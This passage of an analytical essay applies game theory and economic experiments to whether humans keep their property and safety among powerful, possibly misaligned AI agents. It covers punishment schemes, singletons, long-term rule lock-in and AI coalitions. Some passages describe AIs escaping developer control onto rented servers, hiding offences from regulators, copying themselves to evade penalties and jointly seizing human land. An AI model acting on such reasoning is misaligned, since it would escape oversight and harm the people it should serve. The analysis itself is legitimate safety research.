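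Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually be displaced by those who don't. This is plausible if resisting always reduces growth by the same fraction. It is less convincing if resisting takes a fixed amount of resources, or if those who resist can keep what they own even as others outgrow them.

### Growing first and protecting later

An agent that protects others might avoid falling behind by waiting until later to spend resources on protecting them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered how people with AIs on their side would fare against misaligned AIs. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much influence. If a paperclip maximizer spends a century building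 factories before it makes any paperclips, the people's AIs can also build factories for a century and then use them for people.

In the first example, a protector that reinvested everything for 50 years would still own half of the total capital, while one that paid the 5% cost throughout would own about 40%. But a landowner needs to eat during those 50 years. The protector could pay for her subsistence now, which may be a fixed cost, and postpone everything else. She would stay alive but poor, and once the protector started spending more on her, its share of the capital would begin to fall. Postponing avoids the penalty altogether only if the race ends, perhaps because the agents have claimed everything within reach and can defend it.

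In the comments on the post, Wei Dai doubted that people could copy every strategy. They might not understand a subtle one, or they might misjudge what they want, and an AI that respected their wishes would then repeat their mistakes. Christiano had acknowledged that misaligned AIs might gain a one-time advantage if they cared more about the distant future than people do. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Christiano was also concerned that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He explained that he had meant the assumption that people can copy every strategy as a premise for particular arguments.

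Even if the assumption is true, it is little help to people who start with almost nothing. It suggests that a group can roughly keep its share, so people who own 1% of everything could hope to keep about 1%. They would also need capable AIs working for them, which they would not have in an economy where every powerful agent is misaligned.

### Falling behind without losing everything

If property is secure, a rival can outgrow the protector without taking anything from it. A protector with only a tenth of the economy can still keep the landowners' farms as they are. The rival can keep raising its offer for the land, but the protector and the owners can refuse to sell.

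How long the protector stays safe depends on how much stronger a rival must be to defeat it. Suppose strength is proportional to capital, both agents start with the same amount, and the protector spends 5% of its gains on protecting others while the rival spends nothing. If the rival must be three times as strong to win, it can attack after about 131 years at 20% annual growth, or 43 years at 100%. If defence is so effective that the rival must be 100 times as strong, it has to wait about 550 years at 20% growth, or 182 at 100%. If the protector instead spends a fixed 1 unit a year out of an initial 100, the rival never becomes more than about 5% stronger at either growth rate, so it reaches neither threshold.

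Secure property doesn't help with resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose two agents race to claim an asteroid worth 10, and each can buy a faster engine for 4. If neither buys one, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. If only one does, it wins the asteroid and gains 6 after paying for the engine, while the other gets nothing. If both do, their chances are even again, but each expects to gain only 1 after paying for its engine. Each agent does better by buying the engine whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both agents would benefit from an enforceable ban on faster engines.

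A ban appeals to both agents because they want the asteroid as a means to something else, such as metal for paperclips. An agent that valued rapid expansion for its own sake would lose what it wanted by agreeing to slow down. It would also have an advantage over the paperclip maximizer, which must eventually stop expanding and start making paperclips.

Caring about people can put an agent at a disadvantage that it cannot remove by changing its investment strategy. A rival could threaten to poison the air that people need, and an agent that cared about them might have to give in. A misaligned agent that protects people only out of prudence is less exposed to such threats because it can let the people die, but this makes it a less reliable protector. Refusing to deceive anyone would also leave an agent with fewer ways to win a conflict.

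An agent could lose to a rival whose goals give it a competitive advantage, but only if that rival comes into existence and survives long enough to become dangerous. Selection makes this somewhat more likely. If agents differ slightly in how much they value growth for its own sake, those that value it more will probably invest more and grow faster. They will then make up more of the population, even if nobody set out to build an agent that wants only to expand.

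### Bostrom's case for a singleton

If agents can't prevent such selection by agreement, it may have to be controlled in some other way. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined software minds that copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that spend time on friendship, art or games would lose ground to those that only work. Civilisation might keep growing more complex and intelligent while losing everything people value about it. Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which minds do best, and that this would require a singleton.

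If a policy covers only part of the world, the rest can outgrow the part it covers. Suppose agents with 90% of all capital agree to spend 5% of their gains on protecting people, and those with the other 10% refuse. The refusers will own half of everything after 263 years at 20% annual growth, or after 87 years at 100%. A singleton could make every agent pay, or penalise the refusers by as much as they save, so that nobody would gain by dropping the protection. Bostrom counts a well-enforced moral code as a singleton, so a treaty among many agents might be enough if it covered all of them and left none with a reason to break it.

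Some protections can survive without a singleton. If protection takes a fixed amount of resources and the protectors have enough, their share of total resources stabilises. If it takes a constant fraction of their gains but attacks rarely succeed, a protector with a shrinking share may still be able to shelter people until it has too few resources. Bostrom's conclusion is most convincing when protection takes a constant fraction of gains, growth is fast, and a moderately stronger agent can conquer a weaker one. A protector that uses 20% of its gains for protection while its rival doubles every year has about 10 years before the rival is three times as strong. If protection took 1% of gains, the rival grew by 20% a year, and an attacker had to be 100 times as strong to win, the protector would have more than 2,700 years, provided growth could continue that long.

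## Punishment by peers and by a central body

The refusers in a treaty outgrow everyone else only as long as nobody makes them pay. An agent that skips a protection saves some amount *s*. It also runs a risk *p* that others will catch it and impose a penalty *f*. It does better by obeying if

p × f > s.

Suppose an agent can save 5 by dumping waste on a landowner's fields instead of treating it, and others catch and punish a quarter of such offences. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed 20. If a caught offender must also give back the 5 it saved, that counts towards the penalty, so an additional fine of slightly more than 15 is enough. Deterrence depends as much on the chance of being caught as on the size of the penalty. If others caught half of all offences, a penalty just above 10 would be enough, but if they caught only 1%, it would have to exceed 500.

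Mistakes weaken deterrence because obeying no longer keeps an agent safe. If the others wrongly penalise 5% of honest agents, dumping raises the risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. The penalty then has to exceed 25, which means each honest agent loses more than 1 on average. Setting every penalty at the maximum also works poorly, because an agent that faces destruction for dumping waste has nothing further to lose by attacking whoever comes to punish it.

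### Agents that penalties don't reach

An agent can't lose more than it has. If it owns only 12, a 25% chance of losing everything means it loses 3 on average, which is too little to stop it from dumping the waste. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, has even less to lose.

Copying also makes penalties smaller. Suppose an agent runs as four copies in four countries, and each copy holds 10. An enforcer that can reach only one copy can take at most 10, or 2.5 on average, although the agent owns 40. A paperclip maximizer would regret losing a copy only because of the paperclips that copy would have made. The agent could also build a new copy that owns nothing and have it dump the waste. If the enforcer made every copy liable for what the others did, the agent would risk all 40, but the enforcer would have to find the copies and prove that they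 belong to the same agent.

Some agents may expect to defeat anyone who tries to punish them. An agent with an 80% chance of doing so is punished for only 5% of its offences, so the penalty has to exceed 100. If it is certain to win, no penalty is high enough. Nor can any penalty deter an offence that would destroy everyone who could punish it, so the others would have to prevent it.

### Who will pay to punish

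Identifying an offender may be easier than punishing one. A landowner notices waste on her fields and can tell everyone about it, but she can't impose a penalty of 20 on a powerful agent. Somebody else has to do that, and punishing takes effort and can be dangerous.

Suppose an agent loses 3 points by punishing an offender, and the deterrent effect gives 1 point to each of ten agents, including the punisher. The group gains 7 points overall, but an agent that punishes alone ends up 2 points worse off, while one that leaves the job to another gains 1. All ten therefore wait, and the offender goes unpunished. Game theorists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*, in which an agent that obeys every rule can still free-ride on those who enforce the rules.

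The agents could agree to punish anyone who fails to punish a wrongdoer, but doing so also burdens the punisher, so agents would again need a reason to do it. Kandori's labels offer a solution because they also mark agents that spare a wrongdoer.

If the victim is a landowner, the ten agents might not gain anything from deterring the offender. The next victim would probably be another landowner, so even a loss of 0.1 from punishing the offender would outweigh the benefit to the agents. They would have a reason to punish only if they thought they might be the next victims, or if other agents would punish them for failing to do so.

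Sometimes one member of a group can punish at a smaller loss to itself than the others can. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which people tacitly left punishment to the strongest member, even when that member lost by punishing. A strong misaligned agent would punish only if it gained by doing so.

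### Why people punish anyway

People often punish others even when they don't gain from it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put participants in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens a round. Participants could keep their tokens or invest them in a project that paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens for every token invested. Each member ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone invested everything, and with 20 if nobody invested. A single free rider among three full contributors got 44, and the contributors got 24 each.

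In half the rounds, members saw what the others had invested and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Giving someone one point cost 1 token, and giving ten cost 30. One point from each of the three contributors would cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing.

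Some participants stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others joined a new random group every round. Everyone knew which round was the last. Under standard theory, selfish players would therefore never punish or invest. When participants couldn't punish each other, 53 to 75% of them invested nothing in the final round. When they could, average investments stayed between 50 and 95% of the endowment, and 82.5% of participants in the groups that stayed together invested everything in the final round.

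Fehr and Gächter explain this by anger. Free riding made contributors angry enough to pay for punishment that brought them no benefit, and the free riders expected it. So human groups partly solve the second-order problem through an emotion that a misaligned agent may not have. An agent that cares only about paperclips is closer to the selfish player of the standard theory and would punish only if it expected enough paperclips in return. Misaligned agents could instead build a treaty AI that always punishes.

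### Choosing a group that punishes

Punishment makes everyone poorer at first, so people who can choose might prefer a group without it. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this with seven groups of 12. Before each of 30 rounds, participants chose to play an investment game with or without sanctions. Those who chose sanctions could pay one token to take three from another player or to give another player one.

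In the first round, 37% of players chose to play with sanctions. In the early rounds, players with sanctions earned about 37 tokens each, compared with 43 for those without. By the final round, 93% were choosing sanctions. These players invested 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few who still played without sanctions invested 3 and earned 42.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The main results held in five of them. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions didn't earn significantly more than those without. Most high contributors never punished anyone; the share who did ranged from 16 to 30% across the seven cities.

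Players who paid for enforcement were protecting their own investments, and they did better than those who didn't pay, which seems like the opposite of competitive erosion. But an agent that pays to protect a landowner's field gets no such return, unless the landowner supplies something the agent needs or her safety makes the agent's own property safer.

### Revenge

In all these games, a free rider who loses tokens can do little about it, but outside the laboratory, offenders may retaliate. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) note in *Building the Leviathan* that peer punishment fails when it is too weak or provokes counter-punishment. Players who contribute little also sometimes punish those who contribute a lot. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a paper on collective sanctions, a system of prior commitments can limit this.

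Revenge makes the second-order problem worse. In the example with ten agents, the punisher lost 3 by punishing. If the offender has a 50% chance of retaliating and destroying property worth 10, the punisher's expected loss rises to 8. The group would still gain 2, but a lone punisher's net loss would rise from 2 to 7. Victims of stronger offenders need more help, but other agents are less willing to provide it.

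Concentrating the power to punish can help groups cooperate. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, groups that relied on ordinary peer punishment failed to stop free riding. In groups whose members could transfer their punishing power to each other, cooperators who didn't punish gave their power to people who were willing to, and these groups sustained cooperation.

### Paying for a police force

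A group can also fund a punisher in advance. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared this with peer punishment in 20 groups of five. Six groups ended up with only peer punishment, six with only a jointly funded "police", and eight with both. In each round, a player could stay out and take €0.40, or join and decide whether to put €0.50 into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among those who joined. If all five contributed and nobody punished, each earned €1.05.

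Players decided whether to pay €0.50 for the police before they knew what the others had contributed. Each free rider then lost €1 for every player who had paid. With peer punishment, players saw the contributions first and could then pay €0.50 per free rider to fine that person €1. Peer punishment therefore costs nothing when everybody contributes, whereas the police cost the same whether or not anyone free rides. For a player who always supports punishment, the two cost the same with one free rider per round, and the police are cheaper with more.

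In the first ten rounds of the main game, only free riders risked a fine. Players whose only option was the police rarely paid for them, as one would expect from the second-order problem. For the next 15 rounds, the fines also applied to people who contributed but didn't punish, and the police became the main form of punishment. In the groups with both options, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and three members of a group never used peer punishment in the same round.

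If all five players were paying for the police, one who stopped would save €0.50 but lose €4, so none had a financial reason to stop. But contributing and paying for the police left each player with only €0.55, about half what they could have earned by contributing without any punishment. In the groups with only a police force, average earnings under the new rule were about €0.51 a round, compared with about €0.79 under peer punishment. A cheaper police force would have wasted less, but Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made theirs inefficient to find out whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one.

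The experiment also supplied the rule that made the police effective. Real agents would have to establish that rule themselves, and few would want to contribute first. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in earlier models of very large populations, a jointly funded punisher rarely emerges because too many agents free-ride on its funding. In the paper's own model, a temporary fund that rewards contributors, including those who fund punishment, can lead a population of free riders to support a punisher.

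The laboratory evidence doesn't clearly favour either peer or central punishment. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment worked better, and other research in which central punishment worked better if the group had elected the authority. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, reports that punishment promotes cooperation more effectively when group members decide on it by consensus. The findings on elected authorities and consensus are of limited use to landowners who have no vote.

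### What a specialist changes

An enforcer also needs a reason to punish. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models a group of producers who each choose, every round, how much to contribute to something that benefits all the other members. Without an enforcer, the group's best option is the grim trigger, in which members stop cooperating for good once they see someone contribute too little. One member can instead stop producing and become an enforcer, who hurts producers that contribute too little, at some loss to itself. The enforcer also benefits from the producers' cooperation, perhaps by taxing it. If it fails to punish an offender, the producers stop cooperating and it loses that income.

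Take a group of seven in which a producer who spends x gives every other member a benefit b(x), and assume that each unit the enforcer spends on punishment costs the offender one unit. The most that a producer can be made to spend is given by

x = δ × 6b(x) without an enforcer,

x = δ/(1 − δ) × 6b(x) with one.

Without an enforcer, a producer has to spend x in every round to keep the cooperation of the six others. An enforcer spends on a punishment once and keeps the cooperation of six producers in all later rounds, so its side of the calculation has the larger factor δ/(1 − δ). It is therefore willing to impose a heavy penalty, and producers spend more to avoid it. The results below use b(x) = 2√x and δ = 0.25.

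| | Seven producers | Six producers and an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| **Each producer spends** | 9 | 16 |
| **Each other member gains from this** | 6 | 8 |
| **Each producer's payoff** | 27 | 24 |
| **Enforcer's payoff** | none | 48 |
| **Group total** | 189 | 192 |

The enforcer raises cooperation and slightly increases the group's total, but in this example the enforcer takes more than the gain, leaving the producers worse off. In a group of five with the same numbers, even the total would fall, from 60 to about 57, because the group can less easily spare a producer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that an enforcer increases cooperation if the members are patient enough, the group is large enough or punishment is effective enough. If punishment is ineffective enough, the group is better off when everyone produces.

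Their main result is that a sufficiently effective enforcer should be the only one to punish a producer, and should do so only once. Adding a boycott can weaken deterrence because, in the basic model, producers can't withdraw cooperation from an offender without also withdrawing it from the enforcer. Suppose a boycott would make the offender and the enforcer each lose 1. The enforcer would then be willing to spend 1 less on punishment. If the offender loses 3 for each unit the enforcer spends, the boycott reduces the offender's total loss by 2. If the offender loses only 0.5 per unit, the boycott increases the total loss by 0.5, so groups with a weak enforcer should use both the boycott and the enforcer's penalty. If producers can withdraw cooperation from the offender alone, the best combination is the enforcer's penalty plus ostracism.

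A community with an effective enforcer still needs the threat to stop cooperating, but it directs that threat at the enforcer. This also makes accidents less dangerous. Under the grim trigger, a single mistake by a producer can destroy cooperation. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then fails to punish it. If every agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance of this happening with any one producer is about 1 in 10,000.

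These results are strongest when everyone can see what everyone else has done. They largely hold if producers see only their own dealings and their partners' latest ones, as long as the enforcers are fully informed. If the enforcers know less than the producers, more complicated punishments can work better, but in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example the improvement is less than a thousandth of one per cent.

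Effectiveness in this model takes into account the cost and risk of investigating and catching an offender. AI might make enforcement much more effective by letting one enforcer monitor a huge number of dealings. But pursuing a powerful agent, the kind of offender a landowner most needs protection from, could remain expensive.

### Members and outsiders

Everyone in these experiments stood to gain from cooperation. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, every participant could lose from free riding and could punish it. None of the experiments tested whether a group would protect someone who could neither contribute nor punish.

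Punishment can sustain a rule that every member must help rob outsiders, as well as a rule against robbing them. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, the nearest thing to an outsider was a player who stayed out of the game. That player kept the €0.40 because the rules gave the other four no way to take it. If the rules had let them share it, each could have gained 10 cents, and they could have used the police to fine anyone who refused to join in taking it.

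Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that a self-interested enforcer would spend no more on protecting a landowner than the value of the future payments it would lose by failing to protect her. If she pays it 1 a year in tax and its annual δ is 0.9, her future payments are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to it. It would spend up to 9 on punishing someone who robbed her, which probably wouldn't be enough against a powerful agent. If the agents pay it 1,000 a year and would stop paying as soon as it let anyone rob her, it has 9,000 at stake and would defend her against almost anyone. So her protection depends mostly on whether the agents would stop paying, and they have no reason to do so unless they see her robbery as a threat to themselves.

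### What the law can punish today

Existing law punishes the people and companies behind an AI system. For example, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. The deterrence condition applies to these companies in the usual way.

An AI agent that doesn't care about its developer's profits loses nothing when the developer is fined, unless the developer responds by retraining it or shutting it down. Suppose the regulator catches a quarter of an agent's offences, and the developer shuts the agent down half the time after being fined. The agent then has a 12.5% chance of being shut down for each offence. If it gains 5 from an offence, it must stand to lose more than 40 from a shutdown to be deterred. The agent also has a reason to hide its offences from both the developer and the regulator.

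A court could fine the agent itself only if the agent owned something the court could take. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let agents own such assets. If an agent escaped its developer's control and ran on servers it had rented, the regulator could still fine the developer, but the developer could no longer retrain the agent or shut it down.

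## Keeping the enforcer from turning on the weak

An enforcer strong enough to punish every agent is also strong enough to rob any of them. It might leave its subjects something, as Olson's self-interested ruler does, but only as much as suits it. To keep more than that, its subjects must be able to overpower it together, even if none could alone. The obvious way for the enforcer to prevent them from uniting is to buy off some of them with what it takes from the others.

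### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Weingast (1997) treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups and can leave both alone, rob both, or rob one and share the loot with the other. Each group then decides whether to resist, and the robbery fails only if both do.

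Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign payoffs to a laboratory version of the model. A robbed group loses 6, of which the ruler gains 3 and the rest is wasted. If the ruler robs only one group, it passes 1 of the 3 to the other. Suppose also that a group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance succeeds. The table shows each group's gain or loss, with A's first, if the ruler robs A and shares with B.

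| | B resists | B accepts its share |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | −1, −1 | −7, +1 |
| **A gives in** | −6, 0 | −6, +1 |

B is better off accepting its share, whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it gives in and loses 6 instead of 7. The ruler keeps 2. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse case, in which the ruler robs B.

The ruler can sometimes rob both groups at once. Each group then gains by resisting if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will resist too, but if each expects the other to give in, both give in. Leaving everyone alone isn't an equilibrium in a single round, even though it would waste nothing, because the ruler can always gain 2 by robbing one group and bribing the other. B could promise beforehand to help A, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

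### A line that both groups defend

Suppose the groups face the same ruler in every round and agree on a public line. Robbing either of them is a violation, and both will resist it. If B takes a bribe anyway, A stops helping B, and the ruler robs B in every later round. Taking the bribe leaves B 2 better off now, since it gets 1 instead of −1, but it then loses 6 a round. B does better by resisting if

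6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which means δ has to be at least 0.25. If a failed robbery leaves the ruler worse off than no robbery, the ruler respects the line out of self-interest. This is what Weingast means by a self-enforcing limit on the state.

The limits on what a ruler may seize have to be public because rulers rarely admit to robbery. If the ruler seizes group A's property and calls it a tax or a fine, group B might sincerely believe that A has nothing to complain about. A constitution can settle in advance which seizures both groups will treat as violations.

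The agreement also depends on B's fear of becoming the victim. Suppose that after a breakdown B has a probability q of being robbed in every later round, and otherwise remains the ruler's favourite. B then expects to lose 7q − 1 per round. If q is one half, δ has to be at least 0.44. If q is less than one in seven, B expects to gain from the breakdown and won't resist, however patient it is.

Cason and Mui point out that repeated dealings help the ruler too, because it can keep rewarding a loyal favourite and make a disloyal one the next victim. A favourite that sides with the victim then has to hope the victim will return the help, even though the ruler is offering the former victim a bribe. In the experiment, people playing the ruler did target favourites that had resisted. Repetition made robbery less common than in a single round, but rulers still tried to divide the groups at least half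 the time. Favourites resisted significantly more often when the experimenters reassigned the group labels at random each round, so that the ruler couldn't tell which favourite had resisted.

Robbery fell substantially when the two groups could signal their intentions. Cason and Mui attribute this to people who dislike the ruler's robbery enough to oppose it against their own interest. In their model, a favourite with this dislike announces that it will resist and does so, while one that cares only about its own payoff announces that it will give in. Misaligned agents are more like the second type, so a victim would mostly learn from their signals that no help was coming.

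### A group that cannot resist

Suppose A is replaced by landowners whose resistance makes no difference. If stopping the ruler still takes two groups, nobody can stop it, and it robs everyone. If B can stop the ruler alone, B is safe without the landowners' help. The ruler can then rob the landowners and offer B the usual 1 for allowing it.

B gets 1 by accepting and −1 by defending the landowners. Defending them gains B nothing later, because they could never have come to its aid. So no δ is high enough to make B resist when the landowners are the victims, although a δ of 0.25 was enough when the victim was A.

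A second strong group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A and B can stop the ruler together, and have agreed to defend each other. The ruler takes 6 from the landowners, loses 3 to waste, keeps 1 and gives 1 each to A and B. The agreement between A and B survives, since each still needs the other. They could extend it to the landowners, but the ruler, A and B all gain by leaving the landowners out.

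The ruler also makes this robbery easier to arrange. It can announce a new law, whereas a plotter among equals would have to recruit partners in secret. A and B also have nobody to report the robbery to.

According to *Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman 2002), one factor that makes a self-enforcing constitution possible is that no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. Powerful agents of similar strength could meet that condition among themselves. It fails between any of them and a much weaker landowner, even if the constitution names her as a full citizen.

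### A judge without an army

A community can have law without anyone holding a monopoly on force. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) showed that ordinary members can do all the punishing if one institution publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. That institution, which might be a council of village elders or a merchants' guild, needs no power to punish.

In their model, a seller deals with two buyers in every round. Suppose each buyer pays 10 in advance for goods that are worth 15 to the buyer and that the seller can supply for 6. Everyone's discount factor, δ, is 0.9. The seller can occasionally keep a buyer's money and deliver nothing useful, which saves it 6. If only that buyer boycotts it in the next round, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, so it gains by cheating. If both buyers boycott it, the seller loses 7.2 and does better by staying honest.

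The second buyer has a reason to join the boycott even though the seller didn't cheat it. Suppose the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in one round out of ten. Without deterrence, a buyer's goods are worth 13.5 on average, which leaves it with 3.5 after paying. With deterrence, it keeps 5. By joining the boycott, the second buyer gives up 3.5 for one round and gains 1.5 in every later round, a total worth 13.5 today. If it stays out, the first buyer infers that the rules no longer serve it and stops boycotting too, which leaves the seller free to cheat both.

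All this requires the buyers to agree on what counts as cheating. One may need its goods within a day, while the other can wait a month, and neither can easily check the other's reasons. A public ruling gives them a common answer.

A boycott can be worthwhile for a buyer even if the institution's rulings don't always match the buyer's own view. With these numbers, the second buyer gains by joining if the institution would recognise at least 26% of the wrongs the seller might do to that buyer. The buyer that starts the boycott needs the institution to recognise at least 55%, even if that buyer is certain the other will join, because it goes without the goods for two rounds instead of one.

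Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain several features of law. Rules have to cover the problems of both buyers, or one of them won't take part. They also have to be public and give a single answer, since a boycott fails if the buyers disagree about when to start it. The judge should have no stake in the case. The rules must also stay fairly stable for a long time, because buyers give up trade now in return for protection later.

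But the rules only have to protect those whose help the others need to enforce them. Hadfield and Weingast consider a community with three buyers, two from the elite and one peasant, where a boycott by the two elite buyers is enough to deter the seller from cheating. The law could then be general, public and stable, and still treat cheating as wrongful only when the victim belongs to the elite.

The peasant's position improves if the other buyers might need her for a boycott. For example, the seller might be able to deal with only two of the three buyers in the next round, with each pair equally likely. The others can't know in advance whether they will need the peasant, so the rules have to cover her too. People who still buy a lot from the agents might be in this position, but a landowner who grows her own food and buys nothing is not.

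Separating judgement from force removes one danger, because a judge without an army can't seize the land. A misaligned judge could still sell its rulings. If it sold too many against the strong agents, they would stop following it. But the strong agents would lose nothing by following a judge that sold rulings only against landowners, and they might even buy those rulings themselves.

Boycotts also fail against an agent that can make everything it needs. Stopping that agent takes force, and somebody has to control it.

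### Who carries out the orders

Human rulers depend on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks to carry out their orders, and these officials may refuse. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that human rights laws can restrain a government by coordinating what officials expect one another to do. An official is more willing to refuse an order if she thinks her colleagues will too.

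Suppose an official loses 3 if she refuses an order that succeeds anyway, because the ruler dismisses her. If she carries out an order that fails, she loses 5, because a court convicts her. If s is the chance that the order succeeds, she does better by refusing when

3s < 5(1 − s),

so when s is below 62.5%. That chance depends on how many other officials refuse. When everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that the others know it, each has more reason to expect refusals. A law can therefore make an illegal order fail even if no single official could stop it.

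Rulers also need supporters to gain power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) describes a leader who is tempted to deny his supporters their reward once he no longer needs them. Supporters who foresee this will be reluctant to fight for him, so a leader under constitutional constraints can have an advantage over an absolute ruler. Strong agents would have a similar reason to insist on limits before they armed an enforcer. They would probably ask for limits that protect the enforcer's supporters, and landowners have little support to offer.

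An automated police force has no officials to coordinate. If 10,000 copies of one AI carry out the orders, they will probably judge an illegal order in much the same way, so either nearly all of them refuse or nearly none do. The landowner they are sent to evict then depends on the goals that the builders gave the system, because she can't hope that some officers will have scruples or fear a trial.

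### Rules that could last for a million years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make it possible to enforce a set of rules for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They take no firm view on how likely this is to happen, but they think it would work if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution to enforce the rules and gave it the means to defend itself.

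The institution would first have to preserve the meaning of its rules. Written laws leave gaps, which later readers fill in their own way. An AI enforcer could instead store whole minds that had learned what the founders wanted, and ask them about cases nobody had foreseen. To protect the stored data, it could keep several copies and use the version most of them agree on. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. With copies spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

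Even with perfect storage, the AIs that apply the rules might change as they learn. The institution could regularly reset them to a state it had tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, present the facts to each in a different order and compare their verdicts. If an argument kept changing the judges' values, the institution could withhold it from them, and might even stop philosophical research altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about preventing this drift than about storing the data, but still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate it.

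The institution would also have to remain stronger than everyone else. If it began with unchallenged military and economic power, it could build as many loyal AIs as it needed and watch for anyone developing weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or escaping into space. It might not need to watch everyone, but it probably could. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $87,600 a year. If the price fell tenfold every decade, this would drop to $876 after 20 years.

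Many oppressive regimes have ended in ways that such an institution could prevent. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Dictators die and their successors sometimes change course, but the stored judges wouldn't die. That difference may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Forethought, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. Coups also need soldiers to take part or stand aside, which loyal AI soldiers wouldn't do.

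A mistake in the founding rules could therefore become permanent. Suppose the rules guarantee every landowner 3 units a year when a year's food costs 2. If the price of food rises by 5% a year, the guarantee will no longer cover it after nine years. An ordinary legislature could raise the payment, but a fixed institution would keep paying 3 units unless its stored judges concluded that the founders had meant landowners to have enough to eat. Founders who didn't care about the landowners would not have intended that.

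The same permanence would help the landowner if the rules protected her properly. People might negotiate good terms while they still had something the agents wanted, and the institution would keep enforcing those terms after people had lost their bargaining power. Most other protections weaken as the weaker party becomes less useful. The outcome for landowners depends heavily on whether the founders write the rules while landowners still have bargaining power.

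Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every change except those made through an approved route, such as a democratic vote. It could also start with rules intended to last a few decades and extend them gradually, which would leave time to find mistakes. But a route for correcting the rules can also be used to remove protections. If every AI has a vote and can copy itself, the AIs could soon outvote the landowners and lawfully abolish their guarantee.

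Whoever writes the founding rules and builds the AIs controls this kind of enforcer at the start. After that, if it works as intended, nobody outside the institution can restrain it except through the approved routes. The argument assumes that builders can align roughly human-level AIs with the chosen rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if builders can't, the more likely result is that misaligned AIs rule the world. Misaligned founders who knew how to align their enforcer would get one loyal to them, and it could enforce a treaty to divide up the landowners' land for as long as any remained.

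### A coalition that restrains dominators

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks proposes that a coalition of cooperative AIs, rather than a single enforcer, restrain any AI that tries to dominate the others. No one member would control all the force, and the rest could restrain a member that tried to seize power.

Suppose the coalition has five members with a power of 10 each, and an outside agent has a power of 45. The coalition can win only if all five members act, so the outsider can save itself by bribing one of them, much as Weingast's ruler bribes one group. If the outsider has a power of only 25, it has to bribe three members. The coalition is therefore much harder to divide if it acts while the outsider is still weak.

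Acting early requires the members to agree early on what counts as an attempt to dominate. An agent that doubles its fleet of drones could be planning an attack or just delivering more parcels. Suppose all five members have to act, and each has an independent 80% chance of recognising a real threat. All five will recognise it only 33% of the time. If they all follow a public judge that is as perceptive as one member, they will act together against 80% of real threats. A judge like the one in Hadfield and Weingast's model could therefore make the coalition stronger without any force of its own, although it would also become the obvious target for bribery.

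The coalition's members share control of it and are also the main restraint on it. How well this protects people depends on how many members are misaligned and whether their misalignment has the same cause. If five members decide by majority vote and each has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance of a misaligned majority is below 1%. If all five came from the same training process, one flaw could affect them all, and the chance of a misaligned majority could be close to 10%. Using members from different developers would make a shared flaw less likely, though the members might find it harder to trust one another.

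Even when every member of the coalition is misaligned, each has good reason to stop an outsider from conquering them all, because each would lose its own property. None has the same reason to stop a fellow member from taking a landowner's farm. If all five members vote to take the farm, the landowner would need an ally with a power of more than 50 to keep it.

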